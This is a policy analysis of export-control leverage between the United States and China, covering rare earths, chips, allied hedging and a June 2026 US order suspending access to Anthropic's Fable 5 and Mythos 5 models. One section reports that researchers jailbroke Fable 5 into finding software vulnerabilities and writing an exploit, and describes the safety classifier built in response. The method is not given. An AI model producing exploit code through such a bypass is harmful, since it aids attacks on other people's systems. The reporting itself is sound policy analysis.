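| 9 October 2025 | China announces wider mineral controls | Withdraw the affiliates rule (implied) | Trump threatens tariffs, then both sides negotiate | United States suspends the rule for a year |
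| 10 October 2025 | Trump threatens a 100 percent tariff and software controls | Drop the October rules | China negotiates | China suspends the rules for a year |
| 16 November 2026 | United States restricts remote access | None | China threatens countermeasures | None |
| 17 November 2026 | China threatens unspecified countermeasures | Reconsider the remote-access rule | The rule takes effect | None; China extends its minerals suspension |
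| 25 November 2026 | United States proposes a 20 percent tariff, or 40 percent if talks fail | Keep to the Busan deal | China reserves the right to respond | None so far |

### Which chokepoint lasts longer

Camba asks whose leverage would have lasted longer if both governments had fully used their chokepoints. He compares the chokepoints on durability, ease of replacement, precision, the effect of repeated use and the supplier's ability to keep up the pressure. He concludes that the American one is stronger on all five.

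In his account, rare-earth restrictions hurt most at the start, because the high prices they cause make new mines and refineries profitable. Prices rose perhaps tenfold after China's dispute with Japan in 2010, and Japan found other suppliers. China refines about 70 percent of the world's strategic minerals, but the refining technology is old and available elsewhere. New projects in Australia, Canada, Norway and the United States could weaken China's position considerably by the early 2030s. Some buyers also have stocks, including the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, which hold about a year's supply.

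Chips are harder to replace than rare earths because the best ones keep improving. Camba adds that Washington can set exact performance limits on chip exports, while a rare-earth ban raises prices for China's own factories. Chinese purchases of permitted American chips also help pay for the next generation of American chips, which keeps China behind.

This last argument has weakened since Camba wrote in January 2026. It depends on China continuing to buy American chips, but Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have bought, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Camba also discusses the effect of repeated use mainly for rare earths, although chip controls encourage substitutes too.

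China's controls are also more precise than Camba allows. The December 2024 ban applied only to exports to the United States, and during the truce China has allowed civilian sales but kept the ban on military users. Camba accepts that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium are slow to replace, because they are hard to separate and China does nearly all the processing. The April 2025 licensing covers both, and World Journal's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026) reports that the latest suspension does not apply to them. Beijing has therefore kept control over the minerals that Camba's argument suggests will give it leverage for longest.

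Even if Camba is right about the long run, a dispute may end before the long run matters. Suppose a rare-earth cutoff costs the United States 10 units a month for five years and nothing after that, while a chip cutoff costs China 0.5 units in the first month and 0.5 more each month after that. After three months the United States has lost 30 units and China only 3. Their total losses are equal after 39 months, and after ten years China has lost about six times as much. Washington would win a contest of endurance, but for more than three years its total losses would be greater than China's.

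The exchanges of 2025 lasted weeks, which is consistent with the view that Washington backed down because it faced the more immediate harm. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that China's mineral controls helped pressure Washington into retreating and that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium.

But dominating a market does not mean that a cutoff would do much harm. The US Geological Survey estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its annual output, according to The Northern Miner. Rare-earth magnets probably gave Beijing more leverage in 2025, because carmakers and defence companies could not finish their products without them.

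Both views can be right, because they concern different American policies. Washington backed down on the restrictions it added in 2025, where China could retaliate before the restrictions did much harm. It kept the controls on the most advanced chips and on chipmaking tools, which are the basis of Camba's long-run case. The United States is also trying to reduce China's leverage. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that on 17 November Trump promoted critical-minerals deals with India, Australia and Japan. If these deals supply enough minerals, China's threats will lose force, so Beijing has a reason to bargain before that happens.

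### Compliance or a truce

A target complies when it meets a demand and the other side withdraws its threat. In a truce, each side postpones its measures and can bring them back. The software deal was closer to compliance, because Beijing agreed to issue licences and Washington lifted the curbs without an expiry date. But Beijing kept the licensing system and could slow the exports again.

The Busan agreement was a truce. Its suspensions had expiry dates, and neither government accepted that the other's controls were justified. The later extensions lasted two months each, so the suspended controls could soon return. A company that depends on Chinese gallium cannot plan a year's production around a suspension that ends in January, so it has a reason to look for other suppliers even while Chinese shipments continue.

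Unlike a one-sided concession, such a truce lets each government respond to a breach by restoring its own measures, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. But the truce works only if both sides can recognise a breach. They disagree about whether slow magnet shipments are a breach or ordinary licensing, and whether the remote-access rule is new.

Beijing's restraint in November is also hard to interpret. It may have extended the minerals suspension because it feared American retaliation, which would be deterrence, or because it wanted to keep the ban in reserve for Miami. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, told AFP that Xi has a strong incentive to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress in October 2027. Beijing could have acted for any of these reasons without accepting the chip rule.

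### Divisions in Washington

Trump's officials have made his promises harder to trust. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November curbs, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, and BIS issued them days before Trump met Xi as a friend. On 23 November, Trump then helped restore Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of strict chip controls, as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had resigned earlier that month over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

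These divisions make some American threats more credible. Beijing can believe that BIS and Congress will restrict chips even when the president wants good relations. The Democrats won the midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says they are signalling that they will push for stricter chip controls. The new Congress takes office in January. Lawmakers are also close to a deal on banning Chinese cars, according to the same report. Trump's own threats are less credible if carrying them out would end the truce, because he has put so much effort into his relationship with Xi.

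The effect on assurance is worse. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of further chip controls at 0.8 if it restricts minerals and 0.6 if it lets them flow, because BIS or Congress may act anyway. If those controls would mean a loss of 100 for China, it will comply only if its loss from doing so is below 20, because compliance requires D < (p − q) × H. A demand that would mean a loss of 40 fails, even though Beijing believes the threat. If Trump could show that letting minerals flow would lower the chance of controls to 0.3, the limit would rise to 50 and the demand would succeed.

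Divisions within the Trump administration can still give Beijing a reason for restraint if it thinks the president is the official most likely to help it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option". She thinks China needs to negotiate with the friendlier members of his administration and avoid reimposing rare-earth controls, because doing so would wreck the truce. Retaliation would weaken those officials and strengthen the ones who want tighter controls.

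That may explain why Beijing responded mildly in November, but it gives Washington only limited leverage. Beijing has a reason to protect Trump's position while he can hold back further controls. If BIS enforces the remote-access rule strictly, or Congress passes tighter limits, his goodwill will be worth less to Xi.

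## Whether allies and third states comply or hedge

Unlike China, which could answer American pressure by holding back minerals, most states that buy American chips and models have nothing comparable to withhold. They can comply, refuse and accept the loss, or hedge, which means complying for now while building alternatives to the supplier. Drezner's work on sanctions suggests that friendly states should concede more than rivals do, because they expect less conflict later. The cases since 2023 give this some support, mainly where the supplier asked one buyer for one specific thing.

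### G42's break with China

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, and American officials feared that technology sold to it would reach China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

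The compliance condition, D < (p − q) × H, easily explains this outcome. G42 could replace its Huawei equipment and sell its shares at a market price, so D was moderate. H was large because no other country could supply comparable chips in quantity. American officials could check whether G42 had done what they asked. Microsoft's money was a side payment that G42 received soon after complying.

The Microsoft deal rewarded G42 for cutting its Chinese ties, but cutting them did not guarantee access to chips. Nine months after the deal, the AI Diffusion Rule put the Emirates among the countries whose chip purchases Washington would cap. The rule of November 2026 again requires licences for the Emirates, although preapproved companies are exempt. Neither measure was a punishment for G42 breaking its word.

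G42 also continued to use some Chinese technology. In September 2025 it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This broke no promise about hardware, but it looks like hedging, since G42 depended on American chips while learning to work with Chinese models that nobody could take back.

### Taiwan's restrictions on South Africa

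Like the United States, Taiwan has tried to use chips as leverage. South Africa, which has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, wanted Taiwan's representative office to leave the capital, Pretoria, and operate as a trade office. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 chip-related products to South Africa from November. It suspended the restrictions two days later, saying that South Africa had asked for talks.

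Taiwan's threat was compellence, because South Africa had already begun to downgrade the office and Taiwan wanted it to stop. The notice period served as a deadline. But Taiwan suspended the threat in return for talks before South Africa had restored anything, so the threat at best reopened negotiations.

South Africa had little reason to concede more. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, but this gives it leverage only over buyers who need to buy directly from it. South Africa buys many of its chips inside phones, cars and computers assembled in other countries, and Taiwan's rule would not have stopped those. South African officials also pointed out that their country is a major supplier of palladium and related metals, which chipmakers use. China, a much larger trading partner than Taiwan, was on the other side of the dispute, and giving way to Taiwan would have damaged relations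 with Beijing. D was therefore high and H low.

### Chips as a penalty for digital taxes

On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened countries with digital taxes, which fall mostly on large American internet companies. He wrote that unless they removed these taxes and similar regulations, he would impose additional tariffs on their goods and restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. He named no country and set no deadline.

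Britain, France, Italy and Spain all had such taxes and depended heavily on American chips, so H was large. But the threat was weak in other respects. Nvidia would have lost some of its best customers in an embargo, while the administration was urging allies to buy American AI. The demand covered regulations as well as taxes, so it was also unclear what would count as compliance. A government that repealed its tax might still have faced a complaint about its rules for online platforms.

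Canada had dropped its digital services tax two months earlier, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Compellence worked quickly there without involving chips. The talks had a deadline and a single demand, and Canada sends most of its exports to the United States. The comparison suggests that Washington did not need chips to win this kind of concession. Using them as leverage also gave allies a reason to think that any trade dispute could end in an embargo.

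### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set conditions for the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's two main parts, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a licence requirement for the weights of some closed models (models whose developers do not publish their weights). The second requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

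The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union, could buy chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo would be refused.
- Every other country, as the law firm Thompson Hine notes, was subject to "limited quantities".

A country in the middle tier could import chips with up to 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. The cap was less than a fifth of the capacity of xAI's Colossus, so it would have left room for one serious training project but not for an industry like the American one.

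Governments and companies could both raise these limits. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its national cap to about 100,000 H100s. A company from the middle tier that met American security standards could apply for a special status that allowed it about 320,000. The reward for compliance was larger for companies than for governments, so the rule would probably have worked mainly by getting data-centre operators to accept American security standards.

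The control on weights had similar exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that it covered some weights that developers produced abroad using chips based on American technology, but exempted open-weight models. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send closed weights abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries. The rule controlled where developers could put copies of a model, but did not stop someone in Brazil from using a model that ran on an American server.

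The US AI diffusion rule denied chips to the bottom tier of countries and tried to offer the middle tier conditional access. Governments and companies in the middle tier knew what they had to do and roughly how many chips they would gain, which is a better basis for compliance than Trump's threat over digital taxes. The rule's weakness was that countries that had bought chips freely now had to meet conditions to get them. The European Commission objected that the tiers divided the European Union, since 17 of its 27 members, including Poland, were in the middle tier.

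BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody found out whether the offer would work. BIS called the rule a burden that "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and promised a replacement at some future date, according to WilmerHale. A government that had spent those four months preparing to meet the American standards learned that a new president could withdraw the terms of access.

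### Five countries under the November rule

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now face a narrower version of the same choice. The rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to these countries and threatens penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, so it implicitly demands that they police their own ports and data centres.

Two of the five had started to do this before the rule. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. BIS may have judged these efforts too small, but officials in both countries could conclude that cooperation had not protected them. If they do, q rises, and the United States will find it harder to make a credible promise of relief with its next demand.

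Besides the work of policing, complying with the demand hurts local business. Data centres in Southeast Asia earn money by renting chips to Chinese companies, and the rule cuts off the largest of these contracts. A government that helps enforce it helps end business that was lawful, or that the operators at least had good reason to think lawful. But the same data centres need Nvidia's chips, and Huawei cannot yet fill its orders in China, let alone supply the region.

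This combination favours compliance for now and hedging later. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to apply for licences or close Chinese accounts, and whether they do so will be the first test. Stricter customs checks in Johor, where much of Malaysia's data-centre industry is, would suggest compliance, while orders for Huawei systems would suggest hedging, especially if the governments placed them.

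### The order of 12 June 2026

Chip controls take months to hurt a buyer, but in June 2026 Washington cut off access to two AI models in one evening. Its allies lost access along with everyone else.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying system, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department letter on 12 June required the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

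The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its investors, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a similar account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

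Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Still, unlike the phrase "cyber weapon", its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check.

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this second letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable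 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to give foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quicker reports of jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. Lutnick said his office had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

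### Whether using a model is an export

The order was legally new because Commerce treated a conversation with a model as an export. It used an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown writes that the department had never before controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code.

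Export law covers more than goods crossing a border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A foreign engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. It is much less clear that a customer does, because the customer sends a question, gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code.

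BIS's own record counts against the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016, according to Harvard Law Review, BIS said that potential access to technology was not a release. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

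Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on a large number of its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can similarly work backwards from it to something like the source code.

Rozenshtein offers a different argument for the government, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking some answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. The published letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

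The order's legal basis was also a poor fit for its scope. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied it to every foreign person, so even a hospital in Lyon needed a licence.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, when both models had already been offline for eleven days. The controls ended a week later. For allies, the speed of the cutoff matters more than the strength of the legal case. A developer will usually comply first and challenge the order afterwards, so a foreign government can lose access under an order that a court might eventually strike down. The remote-access rule of November has a firmer legal footing, because it requires licences for shipping chips, not for using them.

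### Denial abroad, pressure at home

For foreign states, the order was denial. Commerce asked nothing of France, Japan or Canada, and none of them could have regained access by changing its policy. In the compliance condition, p and q were equal, because a government would lose the models whether or not it cooperated with Washington. The order also treated allies and rivals alike, although the United States shares intelligence about cyberattacks with several of the countries it cut off.

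In Anthropic's case, the US government's order was closer to compellence than deterrence. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The order then did the company substantial harm, and the government lifted it after the company changed its safeguards and made new commitments. The order also harmed foreign users, although the dispute was between an American company and its own government.

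Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer was OpenAI, which was releasing GPT-5.6. The government did not need to issue an order, which suggests that the June letter deterred other American developers even if Commerce had not intended it to. As a result, foreign customers' access to a second company's newest models also depended on Washington's approval.

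### How allies reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order, which Fortune (2026) had reported would be a key topic in their discussion of AI. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of the most advanced models, but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep such AI to itself.

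Macron coupled this plea with a warning that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, a reminder to Washington that it needs foreign customers too. He also hedged by promising more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored access through "trusted partners" and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In effect, he was asking Washington to allow access on conditions that France could meet instead of denying it.

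Before the summit, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) had described the order as a step towards making such cutoffs normal, and proposed measures for European digital autonomy. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that the order showed how Europe and Canada could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position". Similar calls came from other allies. Kim (2026) asked in the headline of *Mythos Export Controls?*, a South Korean report, whether the United States saw its allies as enemies.

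The order did not prompt all of Europe's efforts to promote its own technology. The European Commission had presented a package to do so earlier in June, before the letter arrived. Governments also announce new funding at most summits, and these announcements commit them to little. Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, writes that Europe has strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacks the technological results that would make it independent.

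The order did limited direct harm, since it lasted 18 days and affected two models that had been available for only three days. But it made a cutoff seem more likely. Before June, a European ministry could regard losing American models as something that happened to China. Now it has a reason to build a substitute, as governments did with GPS. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, judged that doubts about the United States as a partner and supplier were justified, even though the ban was over.

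The order also conflicted with the administration's effort to sell American AI abroad. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that growing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", or national control over AI, were already an obstacle to that effort. Chinese developers stood to gain from the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. It also cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development in Asia, but an 18-day interruption is unlikely to have done much on its own.

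The table compares the cases by what the supplier asked for, how much the buyer needed the supply, and what assurance it had.

| Case | Demand | Dependence | Assurance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, 2023–24 | Cut Chinese ties | High | Investment and a security agreement | Complied, with some hedging |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Meet American security standards | High in the middle tier | Published terms, soon rescinded | No test |
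| Digital taxes, August 2025 | Drop taxes and similar rules | High | None | Demand too broad to test |
| Taiwan and South Africa, September 2025 | Stop downgrading Taiwan's office | Low | Restrictions suspended for talks | Talks |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | None of foreign states | High for the newest models | None | Protests and plans to hedge |
| Five countries, November 2026 | Prevent diversion to China (implied) | High | Weak | Undecided |

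Five of the six cases involve high dependence, but only one involves full or partial compliance, so dependence alone does not explain what states do. G42's case stands out because the demand was clear and the reward was immediate. It is also the only case in which the buyer was a company, which could weigh commercial losses against gains without having to defend the result to voters.

### What hedging can achieve

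A state that wants protection from a repeat of what happened in June 2026 has several options, some far more expensive than others. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over inference, deployment and data, which many states can achieve, from the ability to train the most advanced models at the leaders' pace, which very few can achieve.

The easiest hedge for a state is to run an open-weight model in a domestic data centre. The state needs enough chips, some engineers and a copy of the weights, and its public services can then keep using the model during a dispute. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* similarly notes that American control is strongest while an American company still hosts the model.

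Keeping a copy of an open-weight model protects a state from losing access to a hosted model, but not from a chip embargo. The copy also becomes outdated, and the developer may stop publishing new versions. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that adopts them to depend less on Washington may come under pressure from Washington for doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this hedge both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

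Training frontier systems is much harder because the cost keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. A state that matched the leaders' spending today and then kept its budget level would, after three years, be spending between 1/8 and 1/43 of what the leaders spend by then. Two countries already control about 90 percent of the computing power for such systems. Even a large European programme would have to grow every year to avoid falling further behind.

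States could share the cost. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 meeting that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Producing the second most capable is a more realistic target than matching the American leaders. A model a year or two behind would be enough for most public services and would reduce H in any later dispute. It would help less in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model might find weaknesses that the defender's model misses.

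Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, investment in skilled people, and basic security measures such as fixing known software flaws. The businesses and governments that lost Fable 5 had no contractual remedy. A guarantee from Washington might give them one, for example by requiring notice before a cutoff or exempting named public agencies. Its value would depend on whether an official could override it with another letter citing national security. Guarantees work best alongside substitutes, because a state that can manage without the supplier has more leverage in negotiating a guarantee and loses less if it fails.

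### Access as a reward

Suppliers could make hedging less attractive by offering reliable access in return for something they value. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes asking for safety regulation. He draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology.

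Under the scheme, a government would let a company gather the huge number of chips needed for a frontier training run only if the company accepted oversight, such as risk assessments before training, data-centre audits and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then check that national systems met a common standard. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. To enforce this, members would give each chip a unique identity, record who held it and carry out random audits.

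Belfield thinks chips suit such a bargain better than nuclear materials do. The goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A handful of governments could therefore enforce the condition. But he assumes that progress will keep depending on very large amounts of compute. If developers found ways to train leading models with far fewer chips, the reward would lose much of its value.

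Whether a state sees certification as a reward or a threat depends on its current access to advanced chips. Certification would open a market to a country that cannot get them, but a country that buys them freely could lose access under the same rule, as Poland did under the Diffusion Rule. An advantage of Belfield's plan is that an international agency would apply the standard. A supplier could still refuse to sell, but only by breaking an agreement, not by reinterpreting its own rules.

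That would improve assurance, which was missing in most of the cases since 2023. Suppose a state values access to chips at 100 and puts the burden of membership, in inspections and lost freedom of action, at 30. If it expects an 80 percent chance of losing the chips outside the agreement and 10 percent inside, joining protects an expected value of 70, which exceeds the burden. If it thinks Washington might cut off members too, and so raises the 10 percent to 55, joining protects only 25 and the state stays out. The supplier would have to bind itself as well as the buyers, for instance by accepting that only the agency could declare a member in breach.

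The United States has little experience of giving up that discretion. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and suggests starting among allies that already cooperate on testing AI models. China would be the hardest state to attract, since it has kept out most of the H200s it was allowed to buy. The offer is more likely to appeal to countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which want chips and would give up little by promising to regulate frontier developers, since they have none.

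## How the spread of chips and models weakens the threats

A threat to withhold chips or models weakens as the target finds other ways to get the same capability, because each alternative reduces the harm a cutoff would do (H in the compliance condition). Chinese developers can use domestic, smuggled or rented chips. They can also get more out of each chip and learn from American models by distillation. When they publish the resulting models, other states can use them too. Some published estimates of these channels seem to contradict each other, mostly because they count different things.

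### Chips made in China

In December 2025 the market-research firm TrendForce (2025) expected Chinese chips to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and imports such as the H200 to take nearly 30 percent. By August 2026 it had raised its forecast for the Chinese share to nearly 90 percent (TrendForce, *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026).

Chinese companies' share can rise this much without their selling any more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives 2025 figures from IDC, another research firm. Nvidia sold about 2.2 million AI chips in China, and Chinese companies sold 1.65 million, or 41 percent of the total. If Chinese companies sold the same number the next year while imports fell to about 180,000, their share would be 90 percent. This is only an illustration, because IDC probably counts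 a wider range of chips than TrendForce, but the scenario fits a year in which Beijing kept out most H200s.

Spending plans suggest a slower shift. TrendForce News' *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* cites a Bloomberg survey in which executives of Chinese companies expected domestic products to take 46 percent of their AI chip budgets over the next 12 months, up from 30 percent. Foreign chips usually cost more, so the domestic share of spending would be lower than the domestic share of chips. But 46 percent is far enough below 90 percent to suggest that many companies still count on getting foreign hardware.

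IFP expects Chinese production to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, when it expects the United States to add more than 50 times as much. The Syrian news agency SANA, relaying an Australian report, gives these figures and notes that some Chinese chip factories still need foreign servicing and spare parts. An embargo on finished chips therefore cannot reduce China's modest domestic supply, but an embargo on spare parts might.

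China is also replacing some foreign chipmaking tools. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese companies had 10 to 15 percent of China's chipmaking equipment market before the controls, and their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. CSIS thinks most of the gains were probably in equipment for older chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) still lists lithography machines and memory as hard bottlenecks, so the chokepoints that matter most for AI have weakened the least.

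Factories abroad also make some of the chips that Chinese companies design. The November 2026 rule closed a route that had let those factories ship advanced chips to Chinese designers without a licence. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung then began pausing shipments to customers including ByteDance and Baidu.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first adds up the public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000, and scales the total up for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, giving a median of about 700,000.

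The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate from 10 to 80 percent. It later found another sign of smuggling in trade records, which it reports in *Geopolitics of AI*. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but trade records can disagree for other reasons.

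Before the November rule, IFP expected smuggled chips to provide 7 percent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times. That share looks much lower than Epoch AI's, but IFP counts rented compute, which Epoch AI leaves out, and its forecast is for two years later. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives IFP's total for 2027 as the equivalent of 8.8 million H100s. Seven percent of that is about 616,000, close to Epoch AI's median for chips already smuggled by 2025. A larger total could therefore explain the fall from a third to 7 percent, even if all the smuggled chips stayed in use.

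American policy may now depend on this uncertain quantity. Global Times reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Such a threat gives Beijing a reason to hide smuggling as well as to stop it.

### Rented chips

IFP had expected rented data centres abroad to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, growing from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 2.8 million in a year. For November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth. If it counts only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. In April it had put the rented share of all China's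 compute at more than a third, and it trusted its estimate of the total only to within an order of magnitude, as it explained in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

Rented chips matter more than their share suggests because leading developers use them for their hardest work. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An analysis that ChinaTalk cites found signs of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after Hopper, in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled them.

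Renting, unlike smuggling, leaves the supplier with leverage, because Washington can see large data centres and has authority over the companies that sell them chips. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Until November 2026, the United States could have threatened to close this channel unless China met some demand. It closed the channel without making a demand, so if BIS enforces the rule strictly, the United States denies China the compute but can no longer use that threat.

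ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much it delays China's compute from reaching a given level. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping roughly half of the rented compute. Enforcement is the largest unknown. BIS will review licences case by case but has not stated its criteria, and a broad reading of the exemption for recommendation systems could let much of the renting continue.

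The rule may already be affecting developers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind schedule. One source said the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and models often come out late for other reasons.

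### Efficiency and distillation

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, while reaching any given level of capability takes less and less.

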